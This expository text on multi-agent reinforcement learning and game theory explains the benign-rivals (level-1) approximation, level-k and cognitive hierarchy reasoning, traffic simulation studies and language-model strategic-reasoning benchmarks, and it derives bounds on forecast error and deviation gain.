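For a specific game, then, it is often reasonable to try a method that has no guarantee and measure the deviation gains of the policies it produces. If the agents see the state and the model fits in memory, this check takes little computation, as does finding one agent's best response to fixed policies for its rivals.

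## The approximation step by step, and its place among levels of reasoning

The benign-rivals approximation uses one agent's best response to fixed rivals in place of an equilibrium policy.

### The procedure

The approximation has five steps:

1. Choose a benign policy $\pi^0$, such as keeping to a quota.
2. Assume that every rival follows $\pi^0$ and fold the rivals into the environment, which leaves a Markov decision process for one agent.
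3. Solve that process. Its solution, $\pi^1$, is a best response to benign rivals.
4. Give $\pi^1$ to every strategic agent. Any agent that really is non-strategic keeps $\pi^0$.
5. Evaluate the joint policy by calculating what each agent now receives and how much it could gain by deviating.

The third step gives the promised value and the fifth gives the earned value. If all the agents are strategic, these are

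$$\text{promised} = V_i^{(\pi^1,\, \pi^0_{-i})}(s_0), \qquad \text{earned} = V_i^{(\pi^1,\, \pi^1_{-i})}(s_0),$$

where $\pi^0_{-i}$ means that every rival follows $\pi^0$, and $\pi^1_{-i}$ that every rival follows $\pi^1$. The gap between the two values is the error in the agent's forecast of its own reward. The deviation gain is a separate matter, because it compares the earned value with the best the agent could do against rivals who follow $\pi^1$.

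The forecast can be badly wrong even when the policy is exactly right. In the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation as the benign policy, the best response is to defect, with a forecast payoff of 5. When both agents defect, each earns 1, but the deviation gain is zero because mutual defection is the equilibrium. The forecast can also be too low. In the game where two agents get 10 each for choosing the same letter, suppose the benign policy is to toss a coin. The forecast payoff for choosing A is then 5, but each agent earns 10 if both choose A.

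### An output game

Cournot competition, a game with one state, illustrates all five steps. $N$ firms sell the same product, and each chooses its output once, at the same time as the others. The price is 1 minus the total output, and production costs nothing, so a firm that produces $q$ while its rivals produce $R$ in total earns $q(1 - R - q)$.

Firms that maximized their joint profit would produce 1/2 in total and share a profit of 1/4. Let the benign policy be for each firm to produce an equal share of that output, its quota of $1/(2N)$. A firm that expects its rivals to keep to their quotas expects them to produce $R = (N-1)/(2N)$ in total. It maximizes its expected profit by producing $q = (1-R)/2$, which would earn it $q^2$.

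With two firms, the quota is 1/4 and the best response to it is 3/8, with a predicted profit of $(3/8)^2 = 9/64$. If both firms produce 3/8, the price falls to 1/4 and each earns 3/32, less than the 1/8 each would have earned if both had kept to the quota. In equilibrium each firm's output is the best response to the other's, so $q = (1-q)/2$, which gives an output of 1/3 and a profit of 1/9. The approximation's output is therefore 12.5% above the equilibrium level and its predicted profit is 27% above, but the firms actually earn 16% less than in equilibrium. A firm would gain little by deviating, because its best output against a rival who produces 3/8 is 5/16, which earns 25/256 instead of 24/256.

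With three firms, the best response to two rivals at 1/6 each is 1/3. If all three produce 1/3, total output is 1 and the price is zero, so no firm earns anything. If one firm cut its output to 1/6, the price would rise to 1/6 and that firm would earn 1/36.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Benign quota | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Best response to the quota | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| Promised value | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
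| Earned value | 3/32 ≈ 0.094 | 0 |
| Equilibrium output | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Equilibrium value | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 |
| Deviation gain | 1/256 ≈ 0.004 | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 |

### Two assumptions

To compute $\pi^1$, the modeller assumes that the rivals are non-strategic. The modeller then copies $\pi^1$ to everyone, on the assumption that all strategic agents act alike.

The assumption that rivals are non-strategic and the assumption that firms act alike can each hold without the other. If one firm breaks the quota and the rest keep to it, the rivals are non-strategic and the policy is not copied to them. The approximation is then exact, and the firm earns the predicted return. If the firms have different costs, they will not act alike, so the modeller has to solve a separate folded problem for each firm, though each may still take its rivals to be non-strategic. The modeller can also keep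 the assumption that firms act alike and drop the assumption that rivals are non-strategic, by looking for a policy that is a best response to itself. Such a policy forms a symmetric equilibrium when every firm uses it.

With two or more strategic agents, the assumptions contradict each other unless $\pi^0$ and $\pi^1$ are the same policy, since the rivals cannot follow both. In the output game, each of two firms produces 3/8 because it expects the other to produce 1/4, but the other has the same information and reasons to produce 3/8. The two policies are the same only if the benign policy is a best response to itself, in which case it was already a symmetric equilibrium.

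Copying also determines which best response the agents use when there are several. If the benign agent tosses a coin in the letter-matching game, A and B are equally good replies. Two agents who solved the problem separately could choose different letters and earn nothing. Copying one solution to both agents coordinates their choices, which real agents may be unable to do themselves.

### What the approximation saves

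With ten agents and five actions each, folding the other agents into the environment reduces the choices in each state from 9,765,625 joint actions to five. Standard methods can then solve the resulting problem in time polynomial in its size.

Folding itself takes computation, because the average over nine rivals' actions has up to $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$ terms for each of the agent's own actions. If the benign policy is deterministic, only one of those terms has a nonzero probability, and the modeller can ignore the rest. A modeller with a simulator can avoid the sum by letting simulated rivals act and training the agent on the results.

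The number of states is harder to reduce. Ten robots on a floor have just as many possible arrangements even if nine of them behave simply. Benign behaviour sometimes removes part of the state. For example, if a Bitcoin miner publishes every block immediately, there is no private chain to track.

The evaluation adds one more single-agent problem, in which the modeller seeks the best reply to rivals who follow $\pi^1$. If the agents are interchangeable, the whole procedure requires solving two single-agent problems, however many agents there are, and calculating the earned value.

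### Levels of reasoning

Behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games, has a name for an agent that best-responds to non-strategic rivals. It is a level-1 agent. Rosemarie Nagel, and Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, developed the level-k model in the mid-1990s to explain why people in experiments often fail to play equilibrium strategies. A level-0 agent follows some fixed, non-strategic rule. An agent at any higher level best-responds to rivals one level below it:

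$$\pi^k \in BR(\pi^{k-1}), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots,$$

where $BR(\pi^{k-1})$ is the set of best responses when every rival follows $\pi^{k-1}$.

The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Garrido-Merchán works through the levels, starting with level-0 players, who pick at random, so the average is about 50. A level-1 player picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player picks 22.2, a level-3 player 14.8 and a level-4 player 9.9. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, which no finite level reaches.

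In these terms, the benign policy is level 0 and the approximation gives every strategic agent the level-1 policy. Garrido-Merchán points out that training against a frozen opponent produces a level-1 policy by construction, and training against that policy produces a level-2 policy. The training procedure therefore determines the level, so a researcher can choose and report it. A level-1 agent's policy is optimal against level-0 opponents, but the other strategic agents it meets are also level 1.

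Computing a level-$k$ policy takes $k$ single-agent solutions, one after another, so the computation grows linearly with $k$. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this growth with models in which each agent holds beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end. Those models become practical only when researchers truncate the hierarchy, whereas the hierarchy in a level-$k$ model is finite from the start.

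The strategy at every higher level depends on the choice of level 0. Researchers have used random play, hand-written rules and many other defaults. In the guessing game, if level-0 players always picked 90, a level-1 player would pick 60.

A cognitive hierarchy changes what the higher levels believe. Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed it in 2004. A level-$k$ agent expects a mixture of all the levels below it, so it takes each rival to be at level $l$ with probability

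$$\frac{f(l)}{f(0) + f(1) + \dots + f(k-1)}, \qquad l = 0, \dots, k-1,$$

where $f(l)$ is the share of agents at level $l$ in the whole population, usually a Poisson distribution. Level 1 is the same in both models, since only level 0 lies below it. A level-2 agent in a cognitive hierarchy hedges between level-0 and level-1 rivals, whereas a level-2 agent in the level-k model expects only level 1.

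Hedging over the rival's level is harder in a game that lasts more than one move. If the rival keeps one level throughout, each of its moves reveals information about that level, so the agent should act on the history as well as the current state. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) treats the rival's level as a hidden part of the state and updates the probability of each level by Bayes' rule. The agent's decision problem then becomes partially observed, which makes it harder to solve. Averaging the lower-level policies would be correct only if the rival drew a new level at every step.

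### Repeating the procedure

The modeller can continue past level 1 by treating rivals who follow $\pi^1$ as part of the environment, computing the best response $\pi^2$, and repeating. If at some point $\pi^{k+1} = \pi^k$, then $\pi^k$ is a best response to rivals who all follow $\pi^k$, so the joint policy in which every agent follows $\pi^k$ is a Nash equilibrium.

This may never happen. If it always happened within a polynomial number of rounds, the procedure would be a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem. One obstacle is that solvers of single-agent problems normally return a deterministic policy, so the procedure can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors with rock as level 0, level 1 is paper, level 2 is scissors and level 3 is rock again. The procedure can cycle even if it starts from the equilibrium, because every policy is a best response to the equilibrium and the solver may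 return rock.

The output game has a deterministic equilibrium, and whether the procedure finds it depends on the number of firms. A firm whose rivals all produce $q$ does best to produce $(1-(N-1)q)/2$. Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium output by $-(N-1)/2$. With two firms the factor is $-1/2$, and the outputs are

$$\tfrac14,\ \tfrac38,\ \tfrac{5}{16},\ \tfrac{11}{32},\ \tfrac{21}{64},\ \dots$$

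The outputs alternate above and below 1/3 and converge to it. The deviation gain at each level is the square of the difference between that level's output and the next level's. It is 1/256 at level 1 and falls by a factor of four with each further level.

With three firms the factor is $-1$, and the outputs alternate forever between 1/6 and 1/3, around the equilibrium of 1/4. The deviation gain stays at 1/36. Level 2 is identical to the benign quota, so three level-2 firms would each earn 1/12, more than in equilibrium. Each firm holds back because it expects the others to produce 1/3 each, though to an observer the firms would seem to be honouring an agreement. With four firms the overshoots grow until the outputs alternate between 0 and 1/2. More rounds therefore bring the outputs closer to equilibrium with two firms, but no closer with three, and they move the outputs further away with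 four.

Responding to a mixture of lower levels can correct the overshooting. Suppose that each level gives equal weight to all the levels below it. With three firms, level 2 expects each rival to produce 1/6 or 1/3 with equal probability, or 1/4 on average. Its best response is also 1/4, the equilibrium output, and all higher levels produce the same. This works because a firm's expected profit depends on its rivals' outputs only through their average, and averaging reduces the swings. With other weights, level 2 misses the equilibrium. For example, it produces 0.233 if level 1 is one and a half times as common as level 0, as in a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5. Equal weighting also fails in some games. Shapley gave an example with three actions per player in which best responses to the average of past play cycle forever.

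Cycles also make it hard to infer an agent's level from its actions. An output of 1/6 among three firms could come from level 0, level 2 or level 4. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, observe that with finitely many actions, the sequence of best responses must eventually settle or repeat, so a game can distinguish levels only up to some depth. They built a five-player game in which the best responses run through ten different actions before returning to the start.

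### Drivers who expect the wrong traffic

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulates cars at junctions without traffic lights. Every quarter of a second, each car looks four steps ahead and picks one of six manoeuvres, such as accelerating, braking hard or turning left. A level-0 car is non-strategic. It plans as if all other cars were stationary obstacles, so it drives on as though everyone would let it through. A level-1 car expects the others to be level-0 cars, so it gives way. A level-2 car expects the others to give way, so it goes first.

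When level-1 and level-2 cars met, they generally resolved the conflict because the level-1 car gave way, as the level-2 car expected. Three level-1 cars at a T-junction could wait for one another indefinitely, and three level-2 cars could collide because each expected the others to stop. Tian and colleagues then ran 2,000 simulations with random starting positions for each setting, counting a run as a success if it had no collision or deadlock. Level-2 cars among other level-2 cars had the lowest success rate. Success also fell as the number of cars rose, and it was highest at roundabouts.

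The benign-rivals approximation corresponds to giving every car the level-1 policy. Each car then drives cautiously because it expects the others to be aggressive, and the likely failure is a deadlock. If the level-0 driver had been cautious instead, the level-1 policy would have been aggressive, and giving it to every car would have caused collisions.

The gaps in the benign policy matter too, because an agent learns nothing about situations that benign rivals never create. In *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a level-1 car trained on a highway where the level-0 cars never changed lanes. In mixed traffic it ran into trouble when another car moved into the same lane at the same moment, or when the car it was overtaking pulled out in front of it. It broke its safety limits much less often when the researchers excluded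 these two situations from the results. They suggest sending the car back to its original lane whenever either situation arises, but this kind of fix only works for problems that somebody has already noticed.

Even when an agent's assumption about its rivals is correct, the problem can be harder at some levels than at others. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016) put level-1 cars in level-0 traffic and level-2 cars in level-1 traffic, so each car's assumption about the other drivers was correct. Other vehicles still entered the level-2 car's safe zone more often than the level-1 car's, possibly because level-1 traffic is harder to predict.

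A car can also estimate its rivals' levels as it drives. Tian and colleagues' test car compared each rival's last manoeuvre with what a level-1 and a level-2 driver would have done, and shifted its belief towards the closer match. It got through the three-car conflicts where fixed levels had failed. In a larger network of four junctions, its success rate per junction was close to that of the best fixed pairings, in which one level met the other. In one run, however, the test car and a level-1 car at a roundabout each gave way to the other for too long. Li and colleagues reached similar results with Bayesian updating and a single rival. Their car initially gave level 1 and level 2 equal probability, and it crossed the junction ahead of a level-1 driver but behind a level-2 driver.

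An agent can also be trained against a mixture of lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) applied this to a simulated car that had to merge from behind a broken-down vehicle into the next lane, through gaps of a few metres. The level-0 drivers followed hand-written rules, with a randomly drawn willingness to yield. Above them, up to level 5, cars at odd levels learned to merge and cars at even levels learned to keep their lane. Each trained among cars drawn with equal probability from all the lower levels. A level took about an hour to train on one processor.

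Bouton and colleagues tested every policy in traffic of every level, with 50 cars and 500 simulations per combination. A run succeeded if the car reached the other lane within 40 seconds and stayed there safely for five seconds. The hand-written policy did badly in such dense traffic. The level 1, 3 and 5 policies each succeeded more than 90% of the time in every environment, but each also collided in more than 2% of runs. Levels 3 and 5 performed similarly, and both did better than level 1 when the other cars were at higher levels, including levels they had not trained against.

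The level 1 policy, which comes from ordinary single-agent training with benign rivals, did reasonably well here, and most of the benefit of higher levels came by level 3. The test was mild for level 1, though, because level 5 traffic contained all levels from 0 to 5, including some of the drivers it had trained with. Besides having more varied rivals, level 3 had the advantage of more practice at merging, because it started from level 1's trained network.

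### How deep do agents reason?

If real agents rarely reason beyond level 1 or 2, a low-level policy may describe them better than an equilibrium does, and its deviation gain does not count against it as a forecast. This view is well supported for people. Li and colleagues report that experiments mostly find players at levels 1 and 2, and Bouton and colleagues cite work in which level 2 or 3 predicts behaviour better than Nash equilibrium. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that people stay at these levels even in laboratories with plenty of time and writing materials. It attributes the limit more to working memory, attention and emotion than to difficulty with arithmetic.

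Field data on drivers support the same conclusion. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) compared level-k policies with the recorded behaviour of drivers on two American highways. By a goodness-of-fit test, the policies could model up to 77% of driver policies on US 101 and 72% on I-80. The test counts a match when it finds no significant difference, so this is weaker evidence than correctly predicting what each driver would do next.

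Language models have looked similar when they answer without reasoning first. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, play 15 two-player games against one another for 30 rounds at a time. Four were classics such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the other 11 were randomly generated. The paper used 14,400 choices to estimate how often each model played at each level of reasoning, from 0 (random choice) to 3. Adding a level 4 barely improved the fit.

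| Condition | Mean level, level-k model | Mean level, Poisson cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules only | 0.66 to 1.13 | 0.44 to 1.25 |
| With the record of earlier rounds | 1.03 to 1.54 | 1.07 to 1.32 |
| After talking to an adviser (a copy of the same model) | 0.27 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 1.05 |

The ranges cover the six models. Seeing the earlier rounds raised the estimate for every model, and talking to an adviser lowered it for every model except DeepSeek's. The estimates hardly changed with the opponent, which is unsurprising when the prompt contains only the rules, because the model then has no information about its opponent.

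We would expect mean levels around 1 from agents who treat their rivals as non-strategic, but these levels are weak evidence about what the models can do. The models had to answer with a single number and no explanation. Some of the games also provide little information about depth of reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, every level above 0 defects, so the choices cannot distinguish level 1 from level 3.

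Agents that can compute at length may reason through more levels than people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* argues that reasoning models are limited by computing budget, context length and training data, all of which can change. Zhang and Sarkar mention a 2024 replication by Kader and Lee that puts reasoning models at about three steps in a family of guessing games, compared with fewer than two for people. An agent that learns a policy can add a level with another round of training.

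That round can be well worth doing. In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018) trained agents on a repeated game of chicken, in which each player would like to stand firm while the other backs down. An opponent that kept adapting its play exploited a level-1 agent, which predicted the opponent's next move from the frequencies of its past moves. A level-2 agent, which modelled the opponent as a learner with a model of its own, did better than the opponent.

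Zhang and Sarkar tested how deeply newer language models can reason, using four games in which nearly every level up to 10 has its own correct action. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70. Each receives that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, faced opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one condition the prompt described the opponent's level, and in the other the model had to infer it from 30 past moves.

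| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when inferring it from play |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49% to 91% | 81% to 91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% to 93% | 10% to 18% |
| Splitting a sum (Nash demand game) | 49% to 88% | 1% to 3% |
| Five-player ring | 41% to 87% | 55% to 66% |

Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest figure for each game in the middle column. It usually stopped one level short, and was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. When the models went wrong with a known opponent, they had generally computed each best response correctly but taken the wrong number of steps. Such models can therefore reason through ten levels, but working out how many levels the opponent uses is much harder.

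The models also took too many steps of reasoning. A single best response is the right answer against a non-strategic opponent. When the past moves were clear enough, the models correctly identified the opponent in their written reasoning, but they then continued for several more steps and chose an action meant for a far more sophisticated opponent.

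## How large the error can be

The error of the benign-rivals approximation has two measures, the forecast error (the promised value minus the earned value) and the deviation gain. If "best" stands for the most that the agent could earn against the strategic rivals it actually meets, the two are related by

$$\underbrace{\text{best} - \text{earned}}_{\text{deviation gain}} = \underbrace{(\text{promised} - \text{earned})}_{\text{forecast error}} + (\text{best} - \text{promised}).$$

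The forecast error and the deviation gain are equal only if the best available value matches the forecast value, and either can be large while the other is zero. In the output game, strategic rivals lower the profit from every output the firm could choose, so the best available value is below the forecast value and the deviation gain is much smaller than the forecast error.

### A wrong forecast with no deviation gain

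Suppose that up to ten agents share a resource that is either full or depleted. When it is full, each agent receives a reward of 2 per step for taking as much as it can, or 1 for restraining itself. Each taker adds 0.1 to the probability that the resource is depleted at the next step. When it is depleted, the agents have no decision to make and receive no reward, and the resource recovers with probability 0.5 per step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the benign policy is restraint.

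Let $r$ be what an agent earns per step while the resource is full, and $p$ the probability of depletion. The values of the two states satisfy

$$V_{\text{full}} = r + 0.9\left[(1-p)V_{\text{full}} + p\,V_{\text{dep}}\right], \qquad V_{\text{dep}} = 0.9\left[0.5\,V_{\text{full}} + 0.5\,V_{\text{dep}}\right].$$

From the second equation, $V_{\text{dep}} = \tfrac{9}{11}V_{\text{full}}$, and putting this into the other one gives

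$$V_{\text{full}} = \frac{11\,r}{1.1 + 1.8\,p}.$$

If every agent shows restraint, $r = 1$ and $p = 0$, so each agent's value is 10. If only one agent takes, it has $r = 2$ and $p = 0.1$, so its predicted value is $22/1.28 = 17.19$. Taking is therefore the best response to restrained rivals. If all $N$ agents take, $p = 0.1N$ and each earns $22/(1.1 + 0.18N)$.

| Agents | Promised | Earned if all take | Forecast error | Value of restraint while the others take |
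|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.19 | 15.07 | 2.12 | 8.59 |
| 5 | 17.19 | 11.00 | 6.19 | 6.04 |
| 7 | 17.19 | 9.32 | 7.87 | 5.05 |
| 10 | 17.19 | 7.59 | 9.60 | 4.04 |

The last column shows that no agent would gain by switching to restraint. This is true however many others take, because taking doubles the numerator and adds only 0.18 to a denominator of at least 1.1. The only Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore for everyone to take. The approximation finds this equilibrium, so its deviation gain is zero, but with ten agents it predicts more than twice what each agent earns.

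Here the approximation correctly predicts what the agents will do, but not what happens to the resource. With one taker, the resource would be full 83% of the time in the long run, while with ten it is full a third of the time. The forecast error also doesn't show whether competition has made the agents worse off. With five agents, the forecast is 6.19 too high, but each agent still earns more than the 10 it would get if all restrained themselves. Only with seven or more agents would everyone be better off under restraint.

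### A correct forecast with a large deviation gain

Now suppose two drivers each choose between a motorway and a side road. The motorway is worth 10 to a driver who has it alone and nothing to either driver if both use it. The side road is worth 1 whatever the other driver does. If the benign policy is to take the motorway, the best response is the side road, with a promised value of 1. When both drivers take the side road, each earns 1, so the forecast error is zero. But either driver could earn 10 by switching to the empty motorway, so the deviation gain is 9.

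The rival's change of policy raised the value of the choice the agent had rejected but did not change the value of the choice it had made. An agent that only checks whether its forecast came true would never notice the increase. Comparing its earnings with those at equilibrium might not help either. In the equilibrium where both drivers use the same policy, each takes the motorway with probability 0.9 and earns 1 on average.

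### A bound from how far the rivals depart

Both errors come from the difference between the rivals' actual policies and the benign one, so bounding that difference bounds both errors. The usual measure of the difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A driver who takes the motorway with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9 differs by 0.2. If two distributions are $d$ apart, we can draw one action from each so that the two actions differ with probability $d$.

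Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let each of $m$ strategic rivals depart from the benign policy by at most $d$ in every state. Fix any policy for the agent and imagine two copies of the game with the same luck, one with benign rivals and one with the actual rivals. While both copies are in the same state, the probability that at least one rival acts differently in the two copies is at most $md$. Through step $t$ the rivals have acted $t+1$ times, so the copies have separated with probability at most $(t+1)md$. The expected reward at step $t$ cannot differ by more than that, and adding up the discounted differences gives

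$$\left|V_i^{\text{actual}} - V_i^{\text{benign}}\right| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (t+1)\,md \;=\; \frac{md}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because rivals can depart at every step, and the other because a single departure can affect all later rewards.

This inequality limits the forecast error directly. To limit the deviation gain, let $\pi^1$ be the approximation's policy and $\sigma$ any alternative, and split the gain from switching into three parts:

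$$V^{\text{actual}}(\sigma) - V^{\text{actual}}(\pi^1) = \left[V^{\text{actual}}(\sigma) - V^{\text{benign}}(\sigma)\right] + \left[V^{\text{benign}}(\sigma) - V^{\text{benign}}(\pi^1)\right] + \left[V^{\text{benign}}(\pi^1) - V^{\text{actual}}(\pi^1)\right].$$

The middle part is never positive, because $\pi^1$ is a best response to benign rivals. The other two compare one policy against two sets of rivals, so each is at most $md/(1-\gamma)^2$. The deviation gain is therefore at most

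$$\frac{2md}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor of two is sometimes needed. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a rival will show heads or tails. The benign rival tosses a fair coin, and the actual rival shows heads with probability 0.4. Both guesses are worth 0.5 against the benign rival, so the solver may return heads. Against the actual rival, heads earns 0.4 and tails earns 0.6, so the forecast is off by $d = 0.1$ and the deviation gain is $2d$. The factor drops out if strategic rivals never leave the agent better off than benign ones would, whichever policy it uses, because then the opening bracket is never positive either. Rivals who overuse a shared resource are an example.

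Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, proved a similar result for games with a fixed number of steps $h$. In their example, a rover crosses a planet and a satellite sometimes sends it a route plan. The satellite also has to manage its battery and other tasks, but the rover only needs to predict whether a plan will arrive. If the rover plans with an inaccurate prediction, it loses at most $2h^2|R|$ times the largest error in the prediction, where $|R|$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty and the error is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. So an agent's model of a rival can be wrong in many respects without causing any loss, as long as it correctly predicts the part of the rival's behavior that affects the agent. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, just as the bound above grows with the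 square of the effective horizon.

The inequality also applies to rivals that are still learning, if $d$ measures how far each rival has moved since the agent last solved its problem. Lemmas in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) similarly relate changes in one agent's decision process to changes in the others' policies. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single rival that moves by 0.001 per round for ten rounds can shift the agent's value by at most 1, out of a possible 10.

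### When the bound is informative

With rewards between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no deviation gain can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound is useful only if it is smaller than this, which requires

$$2md < 1-\gamma.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total departure $md$ has to be below 0.05, so ten strategic rivals could each depart from the benign policy only about once in 200 actions.

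The approximation rarely meets this condition. A single-agent solver normally returns a deterministic policy, and benign policies such as "keep to the quota" are deterministic too. If two deterministic policies differ in even one state, $d = 1$ and the condition fails for any number of strategic rivals and any discount factor.

Part of the trouble is that the derivation counts too much. The quantity $(t+1)md$ eventually exceeds 1, and no probability can. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed this flaw from the simulation lemma, a standard result of Kearns and Singh on how far a policy's value can differ between two similar decision processes. The bound of $md/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the original lemma applied to folded rivals. Lobel and Parr kept track of the probability that the two processes still agree, which shrinks by a constant factor at each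 step but never becomes negative. Their version, in the present notation and for $md \le 1$, is

$$\left|V_i^{\text{actual}} - V_i^{\text{benign}}\right| \le \frac{md}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma md)}.$$

They also gave a two-state example that attains the bound, which we can turn into a game. An agent earns 1 per step from a machine that a rival maintains. The benign rival never fails to maintain it. The actual rival fails with probability $d$ per step, and the machine produces nothing from the first failure on. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 0.05$, the promised value is 10 and the earned value is $0.95/0.145 = 6.55$. The loss of 3.45 equals the new bound, while the old bound is 5. At $d = 0.2$ the loss is 7.14 and the old bound is 20, twice the most the agent can lose. The agent has no decision to make, so its deviation gain is zero for every $d$.

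The horizon matters much less if rivals affect the agent's rewards but not the transitions. Chen and colleagues show that changing every reward by at most $\epsilon$ changes a policy's value by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\epsilon = md$, so the deviation gain is at most $2md/(1-\gamma)$. The table gives the total departure $md$ below which each bound on the deviation gain is informative.

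| Discount factor | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr | Rivals affect rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |

Even an informative bound does not guarantee that the agents' strategies are close to an exact equilibrium. In *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021) proved that if a model's rewards and transition probabilities are nearly right, a Markov perfect equilibrium of the modelled game is an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium of the true game, and they calculated how good the approximation is. They did not show that it is close to any exact equilibrium of the true game. Doraszelski and Escobar (2010) had shown that almost every Markov game has equilibria that can be approximated by equilibria of nearby games, but they did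 not say how near the games must be.

Equilibrium payoffs can differ greatly between nearly identical games. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) gives pairs of one-shot games with almost the same payoffs. Each game has a single coarse correlated equilibrium, which is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the other game, but the two equilibrium values are far apart. In a simple case, one agent chooses between A and B and earns 0.01 more from A, while a bystander earns 1 from A and nothing from B. If the agent's payoff from A falls by 0.01 and its payoff from B rises by 0.01, the agent switches to B and the bystander's payoff drops from 1 to 0.

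### A sharper bound from each rival's influence

The bounds so far allow for the worst case, in which a single action by one rival could wipe out all the agent's future rewards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes, citing Lobel and Parr, that a tighter analysis of the gap between two models cannot improve such bounds much. A better bound has to use some further fact about the game, and the most useful one is how much influence each rival has.

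Let $k$ be the most that one action by one rival, in one state, can change the agent's discounted value. This limit must hold whatever policy the agent uses and however many of the other strategic rivals have already left the benign policy. The derivation uses the performance difference lemma, which Guo and colleagues apply to an agent that changes its own policy. It works equally well when rival $j$ changes policy, from $\pi_j$ to $\pi_j'$, and agent $i$ collects the rewards:

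$$V_i^{\text{after}} - V_i^{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \rho(s) \sum_{a_j}\left(\pi_j'(a_j \mid s) - \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\right) Q_i(s, a_j).$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the game spends in state $s$ after the change, and $Q_i(s,a_j)$ is agent $i$'s value if rival $j$ plays $a_j$ once in state $s$ and everyone then follows the old policies. In each state, the policy change moves at most $d$ of probability between actions, and each unit moved changes agent $i$'s value by at most $k$. The inner sum is therefore at most $dk$, and one rival's policy change shifts agent $i$'s value by at most $dk/(1-\gamma)$.

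Switching the $m$ strategic rivals one at a time shifts the value by at most $mdk/(1-\gamma)$, and the three-part argument then limits the deviation gain to

$$\frac{2mdk}{1-\gamma}.$$

If we know nothing about the game, we have to set $k = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the earlier bound. If we know that $k$ is small, the new bound is informative whenever $2mdk < 1$, which can hold even when $d = 1$.

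In the shared resource, one more taker raises the probability of depletion by 0.1 for one step. This lowers another agent's expected value by $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{dep}})$. The two states differ in value by $\tfrac{2}{11}V_{\text{full}}$, and $V_{\text{full}}$ is never more than 17.19, so the loss is at most $k = 0.28$. With five agents there are four strategic rivals, and the sharper bound on the forecast error is $4 \times 0.28 \times 10 \approx 11.3$, while the true error is 6.19. The bound without $k$ would be 800, which is no use because no value in this game can exceed 20. With ten agents, the sharper bound is 25.3, which also exceeds 20.

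The true errors are smaller than the bound because each additional taker does less damage than the one before, and because nobody can do any damage while the resource is depleted. The lemma can account for the depletion effect, since it weights each state by $\rho(s)$. If the rivals change their behavior only in a state that takes up 1% of the discounted time, the shift in value is at most 1% of the bound. But $\rho(s)$ is measured under the new policies, so a state that benign rivals almost never reach may still have a large weight if strategic rivals steer the game there.

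Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, measures an agent's influence by the largest change in the transition probabilities that it can cause by changing its action. This quantity appears as a separate term in the guarantee for agents that learn independently, and further learning does not remove it. *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (2026) bounds the shift in an agent's model of its surroundings by a constant times the coupling strength times the change in the joint policy. The constant includes the number of joint configurations of all the other agents, so with many agents the coupling must be extremely weak for the guarantee to be informative.

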